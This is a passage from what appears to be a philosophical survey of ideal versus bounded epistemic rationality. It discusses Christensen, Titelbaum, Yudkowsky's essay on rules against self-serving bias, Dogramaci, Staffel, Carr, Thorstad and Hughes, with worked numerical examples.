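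Another objection is that these ideals can't conflict. For every body of evidence, there may be one best response, and a single rule could list them all. Anybody who followed it would be perfectly rational and would have nothing to bracket. Christensen accepts that one could describe things this way, but he compares the rule to one that lists the best act in every moral situation. That moral rule might sometimes require breaking a promise in order to relieve someone's suffering, but keeping promises would still be good. Similarly, it is regrettable that a pilot who understands her sum can't rely on it, even if her doubt is the best response available.

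This affects the use of the ideal agent as a standard. Christensen had been attracted to the view that nobody can be fully coherent but the closer one gets, the better. Yet the pilot would be less rational if she moved closer to full coherence by becoming certain about her fuel. Similarly, the theory of the second best allows that moving a bus fare closer to its ideal level can make the outcome worse.

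### When no attitude is fully rational

The lamp leaves Marta worse off than the pilot, because she can't stably adopt any credence. Earl Conee proposed in 1987 that someone in such a position should neither believe nor disbelieve the claim. They should accept that the claim is true if they don't believe it, and that they don't believe it, but decline to conclude that it is true. Roy Sorensen argued the same year that they should refuse to believe the description of their predicament, however strong the evidence. Marta would then have to deny that the scanner works, even if she had watched it work on hundreds of other people or on 999 exact copies of herself.

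Both proposals have an obvious drawback, which Christensen takes to support his view that ideals can conflict. He warns that although anyone who counts herself as an anti-expert may violate some ideal of rationality, it doesn't follow from Egan and Elga's result that some other opinion of herself would be better.

Suppose a psychologist convinces a manager that he underestimates people with certain accents, that his attempts to compensate will fail, and that he can't help forming opinions of them. The manager then has beliefs that he thinks are probably wrong. This makes him incoherent, but he would hardly become more rational by deciding that his judgement was fine. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues on similar grounds that real people can become more rational by counting themselves as anti-experts. This seems right about the manager, who can at least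 ask a colleague to conduct the interviews.

### Whether one can be rationally wrong about rationality

Michael Titelbaum argued in 2015 for a view that is much less sympathetic to self-doubt. He starts from the premise that akrasia, which is holding an attitude that you yourself believe rationality forbids, is never rational. Suppose that the pilot's evidence requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, but that misleading evidence could make it rational for her to think rationality forbids this belief. To be fully rational, she would then have to believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that rationality forbids this, which is akrasia. Titelbaum concludes that misleading evidence can never make it rational for her to be wrong about what rationality requires of her.

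Titelbaum extends this to mistakes about what rationality requires in any situation, and calls the result the Fixed Point Thesis. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, but Titelbaum's thesis implies that whichever friend originally assessed the shared evidence correctly should stick to her answer.

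One reply is that the pilot's evidence no longer requires her to be confident once she has seen the altimeter. If so, she isn't mistaken about rationality when she thinks she should be less sure. But the thesis also covers what her figures supported before she looked up, and it seems reasonable for her to doubt that too, since she may have misread how the figures fit together.

Christensen would instead give up the premise that akrasia is never rational. He treats avoiding akrasia as one ideal among others, with which it can conflict. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) considers the view that disagreement can require a person to revise her beliefs even if her original assessment was correct. *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (Christensen 2021) returns to conflicts between epistemic principles in cases that involve no paradox. Defenders of Titelbaum can answer that it is very strange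 to say "I have enough fuel, but it is irrational for me to think so". This is a serious objection, but the drugged man who declares himself immune sounds at least as strange.

Titelbaum's view is also hard to use as advice. The friend who got the bill wrong is just as convinced that she got it right, so neither of them can act on "stick to your answer if you reasoned correctly." The view works better as a way of grading what they did. Even then it is severe, because some facts about what a body of evidence supports would take years to work out. By the definitions used here, a person who gets those facts wrong may be bounded rather than irrational.

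### Rules adopted against one's own bias

While the pilot doubts one calculation on one flight, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* considers a bias that people might have all the time. He suggests that humans may have evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they would use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, someone's feeling that it would be righteous to seize power is poor evidence that doing so would help anyone else. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware", and recommends fixed rules against the behaviour it produces, such as never cheating to gain power, even to benefit the tribe.

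A numerical example shows how such a rule can make sense. Suppose 100 people each have a chance to cheat their way into power. Cheating would benefit the group by 10 in one case and harm it by 5 in each of the others. It looks beneficial in the one good case and, because of bias, in 20 of the bad ones. If everyone who thinks cheating would help goes ahead, the group gains 10 and loses 100. If everyone follows the rule, the group misses out only on the gain of 10.

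Yudkowsky words the rule to forbid cheating even when it *would* help, not just when it *seems* to. Otherwise each of the 21 would reply that in his case cheating really would help. Yudkowsky doesn't think the rule is right in itself, and he would not recommend it to artificial minds that lacked the bias and judged the consequences accurately. Minds that exaggerated the harm their actions did to others would need the opposite rule. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He calls his position "reflective consequentialism" because the case for the rule still rests on its consequences.

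In the discussion that followed, some readers pointed out that R. M. Hare had already defended something similar, with an imaginary archangel who could judge every case on its merits and ordinary people who mostly need rules. Others doubted the evolutionary story. One suggested that a politician who does favours for his friends may be behaving just as he did when he was a builder, and that only his position makes the behaviour corrupt. Another thought the essay put too much weight on bias, because even an unbiased person can't foresee most of the consequences of what she does. These objections don't undermine the structure of the argument, since any good evidence of a self-serving bias would support it, and unpredictable consequences are a further reason to have rules.

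A reader also asked what happens when the stakes grow, for example if killing one person would save 500. In the numerical example, following the rule is a mistake if the one good case is worth more than 100 to the group. The rule is therefore not quite absolute, but the biased person it is meant to restrain is a poor judge of when to break it. He may also exaggerate the stakes, so his belief that they are enormous is weaker evidence that they are than the same belief in someone without the bias.

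The most serious objection is claim B again: a mind too corrupt to judge a single case is probably too corrupt to choose a rule. People's rules may favour themselves or their tribe just as their decisions do. This would be decisive if people chose their rules at the moment of temptation and without help. But they can choose them earlier, when they don't know whom a rule will favour, and they can look at what happened to others who made exceptions. Yudkowsky relies on such historical evidence. He also accepted a reader's point that other people can more easily check whether someone has kept a rule than whether he has weighed the consequences honestly. These safeguards don't remove the bias, but they make it less likely to affect the result.

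### What a rule costs the sound

Another of Christensen's examples lets us test claim A with figures. A junior doctor has made a diagnosis when a nurse tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. Suppose a hospital has many such doctors, who have to decide whether each patient needs an operation. Sound doctors are right 99 per cent of the time, and doctors impaired by tiredness are right 60 per cent of the time. A fixed checklist is right 80 per cent of the time, whoever uses it. The doctors all feel fine, and nobody can tell which ones are impaired.

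If a fraction *s* of the doctors are sound, all the doctors' own judgement is right on average 0.99*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) of the time, or 0.6 + 0.39*s*. This is more than 0.8 only when *s* is above 0.2 ÷ 0.39, or about 51 per cent.

| Doctors who are sound | All use their own judgement | All follow the checklist | Only impaired doctors follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.7% right | 80% right | 85.7% right |
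| 50% | 79.5% | 80% | 89.5% |
| 70% | 87.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 80% | 97.1% |

The last column shows what the hospital could achieve if the doctors could tell whether they were sound or impaired. This is the best result in every row, so finding out always helps. Feeling alert is only weak evidence of being sound. If half the doctors are sound, and 99 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the impaired ones feel alert, a doctor who feels alert has about a 52 per cent chance of being sound. A reaction test that 90 per cent of sound doctors and only 10 per cent of impaired ones pass would be far more useful. If those who passed used their own judgement and the rest used the checklist, they would be right nearly 88 per cent of the time.

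Disagreeing with the checklist also gives a doctor evidence about whether she is sound. If half the doctors are sound, and their mistakes are unrelated to the checklist's, a doctor who disagrees with it has only about a 32 per cent chance of being sound. A sound doctor who disagrees is usually right, but she cannot know that she is the one to trust.

As with the office rule about estimates, claim A is correct about what the checklist does, since it brings the sound doctors down from 99 to 80 per cent and makes the impaired ones no better at diagnosis. But using it can still be a suitable strategy for a sound doctor. If fewer than half of her colleagues are sound and she has no evidence that she differs from them, using the checklist is the best she can do with what she knows. The objection succeeds only when people can tell whether they are sound, or when most of them are sound and the rule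 binds everyone anyway.

### How much distrust is too much

Claim B holds for a doctor who thinks all her reasoning is no better than tossing a coin. She would have no reason to trust her opinion that the checklist is right 80 per cent of the time, and so no reason to prefer it to her own judgement. She would also have no reason to trust the reasoning that led her to distrust herself. She therefore can't use her distrust to choose anything, though this doesn't prove that she reasons well.

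The tired doctor in Christensen's example is in a much better position. His evidence is about one kind of judgement in one condition, and he can act on it using abilities it doesn't cast doubt on, such as counting the hours since he last slept. He may plan around his tiredness much as Professor Procrastinate can plan around his laziness. Even with the same tired brain, deciding whether to use the checklist is far easier than making a diagnosis, and he or the hospital can decide in advance.

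The two doctors differ only in degree. If the drug in Christensen's puzzle impaired people's understanding of percentages as well as their logic, the man who drank it couldn't safely infer anything from the 80 per cent figure and would need help from someone sober. Rolf's strategy in the 2007 exchange also depends on one ability, finding out how often people as certain as he was had turned out to be right. Claim B defeats the strategy only if he is as bad at that as at everything else.

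## 2012 to 2026: the dispute between ideal and bounded epistemology

The man whose coffee was drugged may need help from someone sober, and he has to decide whom to trust. Everybody faces a milder version of this problem, because people learn most of what they know from others and can rarely check it. In papers from 2012 and 2015, Sinan Dogramaci argued that people use the words "rational" and "irrational" to deal with this problem. On his account, flawed people set the standard for one another's beliefs, and they can do this without imagining an ideal reasoner. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) adopted much of this account but concluded from it that only the ideal standard is free of arbitrary choices.

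### What "rational" is for

Dogramaci suggests that people praise some beliefs as rational and criticise others as irrational in order to spread a shared set of reliable rules for forming beliefs. Once most of a community follows those rules, its members can pool what they know. Suppose a walker tells her companion that a bridge is down. If he knows that she forms beliefs much as he does, he can rely on her report almost as if he had gone to look, but if she might have dreamt it, he has to check for himself.

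His main evidence is a puzzle about logic. Lagrange's four-square theorem is that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square. For example, 23 is 9 + 9 + 4 + 1. The theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so inferring it directly from them can never lead from truth to falsehood, just as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" never can. Yet a pupil who looked at the axioms and announced the theorem without working through a proof would strike most people as irrational.

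According to Dogramaci, a community approves only some of the valid rules because there are infinitely many, and nobody could learn them all or check that others were using them properly. People therefore approve a small set that is powerful enough for most purposes and treat the rest as off limits. Other small sets would have served equally well, so the choice is a convention, like driving on the left, though natural selection may have partly determined it. Dogramaci infers that there can be no general theory of which rules are rational, since only the convention separates the approved valid rules from the others.

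This does not make every popular rule rational. The gambler's fallacy was respectable enough to appear in a logic textbook, but it does not lead to truth, and people who all adopted it would just make the same mistakes.

### Coherence by degrees

Other philosophers keep the ideal reasoner and grade people by how close they come to it. They then have to show that closer is better, which the theorem about the second best suggests may not be true. Julia Staffel took up this problem in an article with Glauber De Bona (2018) and in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). One argument for coherence is Ramsey's argument about sure losses. Another is the familiar accuracy argument that, for any incoherent set of credences, some other set would be more accurate whatever the truth is. Staffel and De Bona argue, roughly, that people gain a share of these benefits by moving in the right direction toward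 coherence, even if they never become perfectly coherent.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 that her train will be late and 0.6 that it won't. For each claim, she buys a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, at a price in pounds equal to her credence. The table shows her certain loss and her total squared error across both claims.

| Late | Not late | Certain loss | Error if the train is late | Error if it is not |
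|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40p | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20p | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | none | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | none | 0.08 | 1.28 |

In the first three rows she lowers both credences by the same amount. If that amount is *t*, her error changes by 2*t*² − 0.8*t*, whether or not the train is late. This change is negative when *t* is between 0 and 0.4, and lowest when *t* is 0.2, where she becomes coherent. She can therefore know that a small step of this kind will make her more accurate without knowing whether the train is late.

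In the last row she becomes coherent by cutting only her credence that the train won't be late. If the train is late, her credences are very accurate. If it is on time, her error rises from 0.80 to 1.28. On average this change beats staying as she was only if the chance of a late train is above 0.6. Stopping partway doesn't help either, since credences of 0.8 and 0.5 are less incoherent than her original ones but have an error of 0.89 if the train is on time. There is always some way of becoming less incoherent that is an improvement, but not every way is.

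That is a good reason to approximate coherence when people can see where their credences conflict. It helps much less with the millionth digit of pi, because the safe direction is towards certainty in the correct digit, and Marta doesn't know which digit that is.

### One ranking, different facts held fixed

Carr defends the study of ideal reasoners against three complaints. The first is that it changes the subject, because people ordinarily call many of their friends rational, but nobody is rational by the ideal standard. The second is that "ought" implies "can", and nobody can be certain of every logical truth. The third is that the study is pointless, because a standard that everyone fails cannot distinguish a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

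Carr answers with an example about library books. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, but the second holds fixed that she will be late. Carr applies Kratzer's account of "ought" to belief in the same way. People ought never to forget any of their evidence, but someone who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what she remembers. On this view, ideal and bounded epistemologists rank states of belief in the same order but differ over which of the believer's limits they hold fixed.

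If that is right, they have not changed the subject. The ideal "ought" is also consistent with "ought implies can", since it requires only a very weak sense of "can", perhaps no more than bare possibility. The ideal rules still have a point for people who break them, just as the library's rules do for Kerry. They come with back-up rules for such cases, much as Chisholm's Jones, having stayed at home, ought not to say that he is coming.

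Carr argues that a standard that ignores human limits doesn't require people to know everything, because nobody has managed to state such a requirement acceptably. Suppose it is raining in Lima and I am unsure whether it is. A rule to believe every actual truth would tell me to believe both that it is raining and that I am unsure. But if I obeyed, I would no longer be unsure, so the second belief would be false.

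Carr takes a further objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who was writing about politics. A hiker can compare the heights of two hills without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world, so it is unclear why anyone comparing two ordinary people's beliefs should care about the top of the scale. She answers that only the top of the scale is "normatively robust", meaning that it does not rest on convention and its verdicts do not depend on an arbitrary choice of context.

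### Five sources of arbitrariness

Three of her reasons for thinking bounded standards lack this robustness concern the ranking. The first is that rules for learning from experience do not guarantee truth, and which rule looks most accurate depends on where one starts. One zoologist might need to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before she is 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them, while another might need only 19. Each expects her own rule to be more accurate. They will learn more from each other if they agree on a rule, but neither has a neutral argument for hers.

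People with limited minds can follow only a small set of valid rules, as Dogramaci said, and several sets are equally small and equally powerful. Carr points out that this makes the standard for limited people stricter than the ideal one, although one would expect it to be more lenient. For example, an ideal reasoner is allowed to infer Lagrange's theorem directly from the axioms, but a pupil is not.

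Groups then have to narrow the set further, because it is hard for many people to settle on the same large and arbitrary collection of rules. Carr compares this with secret languages, where children took up Pig Latin rather than ciphers that replace each letter.

These points count against ranking people by their distance from the ideal, at least as a description of how people judge each other. Suppose two pupils have never seen a proof of Lagrange's theorem. One becomes certain of it anyway, and the other gives it a credence of one-half. The first is closer to the ideal reasoner, who is certain of it, but most people would say the second is more sensible. Carr allows that Staffel may be proposing a better ranking than the one people use, in which case the two need not disagree.

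Carr's other two reasons concern the facts held fixed. Philosophers usually excuse people for having little memory or thinking slowly, but not for wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. The difference can't be that everybody has the first kind of limit, because everybody has biases too. A limit can also be excused even if not everybody has it, since nobody would call the rest of us irrational for failing to see Lagrange's theorem at a glance if one real person turned out to see it that way. Nor can the difference be that only biases can be reduced, because people can also improve their memory and logic with practice. Carr accepts that there is some difference but thinks the line is blurred and that any sharp line could have been drawn elsewhere.

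Finally, ordinary judgements of rationality make little allowance for individuals' limits. A conspiracy theorist who can't help how he thinks still counts as irrational. In ethics, however, what people ought to do varies with what they are able to do. In Carr's example, Jeff Bezos ought to give $123 billion to charity, and the rest of us have no such duty because we can't. She thinks standards of belief would also vary with ability if they weren't conventional, but that conventional standards would not, because nobody could enforce a rule that depended on the private workings of each person's mind.

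She says that any one of the five would be enough to make her point, but she thinks none of them applies to ideal epistemology. Someone with no limits could adopt every valid rule rather than choose a few. She adds that stricter conventions about forgetting would be useful if we had better control of our memories. As we imagine removing more limits, the conventions that best serve the truth come closer to the ideal rules, until no equally good alternatives remain.

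### How much of the ideal is free of convention

The quokkas are a problem for this argument because the two zoologists did not disagree out of slowness or forgetfulness. Two reasoners with unlimited memory and perfect logic could also need 19 and 23 sightings if they started from different views about how uniform animals are. Carr partly concedes this in a footnote, where she says that theories that pick out one correct starting point may belong partly to bounded epistemology. She also has doubts about whether starting points are a source of convention. But if they are, they affect the ideal standard too, and mostly only logic and coherence remain free of convention. Ramsey knew that these are compatible with being nearly certain that yellow toadstools are safe to eat.

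It is also unclear how much a bounded standard loses by being conventional. Driving on the left is a convention, and a driver in London really should do it. Carr would agree, since she says that the lack of robustness is no objection to bounded epistemology. That lack matters to a philosopher looking for the most basic facts about how people should think, but a juror deciding whether to believe a witness may not be looking for those facts.

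Tomat (2024), in *Cilji omejene epistemske racionalnosti*, reports a different complaint from the philosopher Robin McKenna, who objects to ideal norms mainly because they guide people badly, and less because nobody can fully meet them. A model of disagreement might assume two equally well-informed people who both want the truth. They would do well to talk and move their credences towards each other. But in a real argument one person may know much less and want only to win, and then someone who follows the model's advice may end up further from the truth. Carr's account can handle this case, because one can hold the opponent's motives fixed and ask what is best given them. But in that defence the useful advice comes from the back-up rules, which are the part of the scale that she considers conventional.

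### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers on behalf of the tradition that began with Herbert Simon, which he sums up in five claims. First, the limits of people's minds affect how they should think, just as the limits of their bodies affect what they should do. Second, philosophers should pay at least as much attention to how people inquire as to what they end up believing. Third, good inquiry often uses shortcuts. Fourth, whether a shortcut is good depends on where someone uses it. Fifth, many beliefs that break the traditional rules result from sensible thinking.

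Philosophers have missed some questions by looking only at beliefs. Many theories require people to immediately believe what their evidence supports, although thinking takes time. One could allow some delay, but would then have to decide how much. Abelard Podgorski has argued that the natural way to decide is to ask how a person should think about the new evidence and how long that takes.

An example about trees illustrates the last of the five claims. Suppose someone's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30 per cent likely that it is a birch. If she sees many such trees, she should always say "pine", and she will be right 70 per cent of the time. People tend to say "pine" about 70 per cent of the time and "birch" otherwise, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This pattern, which psychologists have long considered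 a plain mistake, is what would happen if she recalled one similar tree each time and named its kind. Recalling five trees and going with the majority would raise her score only to about 63 per cent, which may not be worth the effort.

Thorstad answers the charge of convention by saying that none of the five claims mentions a convention. A believer in bounded rationality can combine the claims with Dogramaci's account, or can instead say that people should think in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate, or most coherent, given their limits. Thorstad also sees some tension between bounded rationality and Dogramaci's account. Theories of bounded rationality make allowances for individuals, so someone who can easily think longer may have to. Finding out which shortcut someone used also often takes a laboratory study, so a community could hardly base its praise and criticism on that.

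This seems right about Carr's first three arguments. They depend on Dogramaci's picture of what the word "rational" is for, so someone who rejects the picture can ignore them. Her argument about which limits to hold fixed does not depend on that picture.

Thorstad proposes holding fixed all the facts about the individual's own cognitive architecture and nothing else inside the mind. Cognitive scientists distinguish a mind's architecture, which stays the same over time and across tasks, from the particular beliefs and methods it contains. The capacity of someone's working memory is part of her architecture, but its current contents are not. On this proposal, slow processing counts as a limit, but wishful thinking and an inflated view of one's driving do not, since the same mind could have reached other conclusions. Architecture also doesn't excuse a man who forgets his partner's birthday,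 assuming that forgetting can be criticized at all.

The proposal explains most of the usual verdicts, and Thorstad fairly points out that a distinction can be real even when its boundary is unclear. Philosophers disagree about which ignorance is blameworthy without doubting that some of it is. But some of the cases that trouble Carr are harder. People with somatoparaphrenia, for example, believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and no proof will persuade them otherwise. Thorstad classes delusional reasoning as a poor method that a mind could have avoided. If brain damage causes the delusion, perhaps this mind could not have avoided it, and then its architecture seems to excuse the delusion.

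Thorstad also distinguishes two things that people call ideals. One is the most perfect state of knowledge that human beings could reach. Robert Pasnau proposed in 2013 that philosophers should first describe this state and then ask how much of it to demand in everyday life. The other is a test that applies directly to each belief or method, such as "use the most reliable rule you have". In the tree example, a person could in principle search her whole memory before naming one, so recalling a single example is about as bad as she could do when measured against the perfect state. A test that weighs accuracy against effort may still approve of it. Bounded optimality is a test of the second kind, since it compares the programs that one machine can run and does not describe a perfect machine.

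### Inquiry under bounds

Such a test has to specify what counts as doing well. Thorstad gave an answer in his 2024 book *Inquiry under bounds*, which he introduced in a series of online posts. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an inquiry is right when it promotes the most value, and rational when the person also conducts it for the reasons that make it right. Value includes knowledge and understanding as well as health and money. Since people can't foresee results, an inquiry is judged by its expected value, given all of the person's evidence.

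The theory deals neatly with how much logic people need to know. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* compares the question with chess. The rules determine which player can force a win or a draw, but no one can work it out, so it would be absurd to demand that players see everything that follows from a position. How far they should look ahead depends on the stakes and the time left. The same post considers stereotypes, which are uncomfortably similar to useful shortcuts. Thorstad uses the harm a mistake would do to explain why it may be fine to guess that a tree in one's home town is a pine, but not that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary.

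In another of his examples, someone estimates the year of George Washington's birth by starting from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and moving back as she remembers other facts about him. If she stops at 1740, her guess is eight years too late because she hasn't moved far enough from 1776. Psychologists call this anchoring and often treat it as a bias. Thorstad thinks it can result from perfectly rational inquiry, because a slightly better guess doesn't justify the effort of further thought.

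He judges her inquiry separately from her belief, as in his earlier example of the security video, so he does not need to say that the traditional rules for belief are false. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* he describes this as a third way between blaming people for breaking the rules and blaming the rules. He says that people could have avoided many irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally. He is therefore less opposed to Carr than he first appears, since she can keep her ideal rules for belief and he can say that people often do well not to spend their lives trying to satisfy them.

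Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a later discussion of the book. One contributor, Alexandra Peláez, argues that an inquiry can be good or bad as an inquiry, apart from whether it was worth starting. Looking into a conspiracy theory may waste an afternoon, but a person can still do it well by checking her sources and weighing the opposing evidence. Thorstad replies that he can accept this, because calling something good of its kind doesn't imply that anyone should do it. In the same symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's theory is too demanding for his own purposes. If only the best available inquiry is right, then a shortcut that is merely good enough is wrong, and many of the habits Thorstad wants to defend may be no better than good enough.

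Expected value raises a related difficulty. A person's total evidence has consequences that nobody could trace, and the probabilities it supports may be as hard to work out as a distant digit of pi. A guesser who stops at 1740 cannot calculate that this was the best moment to stop. Thorstad can answer that people respond to reasons without calculating them, as a driver slows down in fog. That is plausible, but the test still depends on what the evidence really supports, which only an ideal reasoner could always tell.

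### Hughes on reliable belief

Hughes offers a different bounded theory in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*. He thinks that both Dogramaci's conventions and the practice of measuring people against the ideal give wrong verdicts. His central idea is that it is rational to have a belief about something just when one can have a reliable one. Someone who could only guess whether a hard theorem is true should suspend judgement. An ideal reasoner, whom Hughes calls SuperMind, could prove the theorem without effort and should believe it. SuperMind might also believe that rain is exactly 67.745 per cent likely, while an ordinary person with the same complicated evidence should believe only that the chance is between 50 and 80 per cent.

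Like Carr, Hughes has to say what "can" means. Perhaps I could prove the theorem with decades of study and drugs that nobody has invented yet, so he counts only possibilities that are close to the actual situation. Even this allows too much. In his example, a passenger asks a taxi driver on a busy roundabout what 9 times 12 is. The driver could easily pull over and work it out, but there is nothing wrong with his having no opinion while he concentrates on the traffic. Hughes therefore holds fixed that the driver is concentrating. He does not hold fixed what people want to believe, because then a woman with overwhelming evidence that her friend is a murderer could rationally suspend judgement because she didn't like the conclusion.

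He admits that he does not know what distinguishes the driver's excuse from hers. He proposes to start from judgements about which attitudes are rational and work back to the facts that one should hold fixed. Carr could use this to argue that if those judgements come first, and convention has shaped them, then convention has also helped determine which facts are held fixed.

The theory excuses people for lacking beliefs they cannot reach but not for holding irrational beliefs they cannot give up, so "ought" implies "can" only in the first case. Hughes imagines Morris, who believes that two things are both true but cannot reliably infer that the first of them is. Morris is rational, he says, to suspend judgement about the first, like a patient with poor eyesight who declines to say how many fingers the optician is holding up. But if a man's brain is built so that on certain topics he always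 gives too much weight to evidence for what he already thinks, his beliefs on those topics are irrational, even though he can't help it.

Hughes uses this to answer the arguments for convention. The pupil who leaps to Lagrange's theorem is irrational because she is guessing, which is unreliable, even if her leap happens to fit a perfectly safe rule. He compares her to a passenger without a ticket who escapes a fine because no inspector was on the train. The passenger has obeyed the rule "if there are inspectors, have a ticket", but his approach will not keep him out of trouble for long.

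The two theories differ about people whose abilities don't match those of their community. Suppose somebody of ordinary ability grows up among people like Morris, to whom the step from "it is raining and cold" to "it is raining" looks like magic. Their conventions do not include the step, so on the conventional account she is irrational to take it. If she instead grows up among mathematical geniuses, their conventions would make her irrational for suspending judgement about a theorem they find obvious. Both verdicts seem clearly wrong, and Hughes's theory avoids them.

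The remaining case is a person in an ordinary community who really can see that the theorem follows. Dogramaci thinks her belief is irrational and compares her to Laurence BonJour's Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he is one. Hughes doubts that Norman's belief is irrational, since infants and animals also have reliable senses without evidence that they are reliable. He instead compares her to someone with astonishing eyesight who clearly sees a rabbit two miles away and can rationally believe it is there, whatever her neighbours think. The comparison is persuasive if the person in the theorem case has a record of successes, as people with good eyesight do. Without one, her position is something like that of the drugged man who feels sure of his answer.

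Hughes also questions Carr's contrast between limits that excuse people, such as lack of computing power, and limits that do not, such as bias. Someone who guesses because she lacks computing power is irrational, while a man who knows he is biased about a topic, and therefore declines to form an opinion on it, is sensible. Hughes instead asks whether the limit leads to an unreliable belief or to sensibly suspending judgement. This improves on sorting limits into two lists, but it covers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, and Hughes leaves credences for later. Marta should have no belief about whether the millionth digit is a 7, but his theory does not yet explain why her credence should be one in ten.

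### One kind of rationality or two

Carr, Thorstad and Hughes agree on several points. Carr thinks bounded epistemology is worth doing and needs facts from psychology. Thorstad says he is not arguing against the need for ideal epistemology. Neither he nor Hughes would fault an ordinary person for failing to believe a remote theorem, and Carr would do so only by a standard that sets human limits aside. All three judge beliefs or inquiries by combining some measure of success with a list of facts to hold fixed.

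They disagree about whether people are also subject to a further standard, one for minds without limits. Thorstad describes a weaker and a stronger version of his own side. On the weaker version, ideal and bounded rationality are different assessments, and a person can be rational by one and irrational by the other. On the stronger version, there is only one kind of rationality, and theories that ignore human limits are false accounts of it. He leans towards the stronger version but does not insist on it. His best argument compares this with action, where nobody thinks there is a second kind of rationality that requires people to lift five-ton boulders.

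Carr thinks there is a single "ought" of belief, but that the truth of an "ought" claim depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Her view therefore does not fit neatly into either description. She can say both that Marta ought to be certain of the right digit and that Marta ought to have a credence of one in ten. On the stronger view, the first statement is false. The boulder example does make that statement sound odd, because it would be better if a passer-by lifted a boulder off someone trapped under it, but it would be strange to say that he ought to.

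Much of this disagreement disappears if the first statement evaluates only Marta's credence and not Marta herself. It would then mean that certainty in the right digit is the better state of belief, which Thorstad has no reason to deny. The same distinction helps with Hughes's objection to Staffel and others, who call ordinary people less than ideally rational. He replies that the patient at the optician's is no less rational than somebody with perfect eyesight. The two sides want to use the word "rational" differently, but their claims are compatible. A credence may be far from the best one, as Staffel can say, even if the person who has it has used her abilities as well as anybody could, as Hughes can say.

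The question of which limits to hold fixed is harder to divide up in this way. Suppose again that a man's brain is built to favour what he already believes. Hughes calls the resulting beliefs irrational. On Thorstad's proposal, the answer depends on whether the bias is part of the man's architecture. If it affects only a few topics, it probably isn't, because architecture stays the same across tasks. But if it affected all his thinking and he could do nothing about it, Thorstad would have to excuse the way he inquires, though perhaps not the resulting beliefs. Carr thinks that ordinary speakers will call such a man irrational and also say that his beliefs are rational given how his mind works. She sees no fact that makes one of these descriptions the right one.
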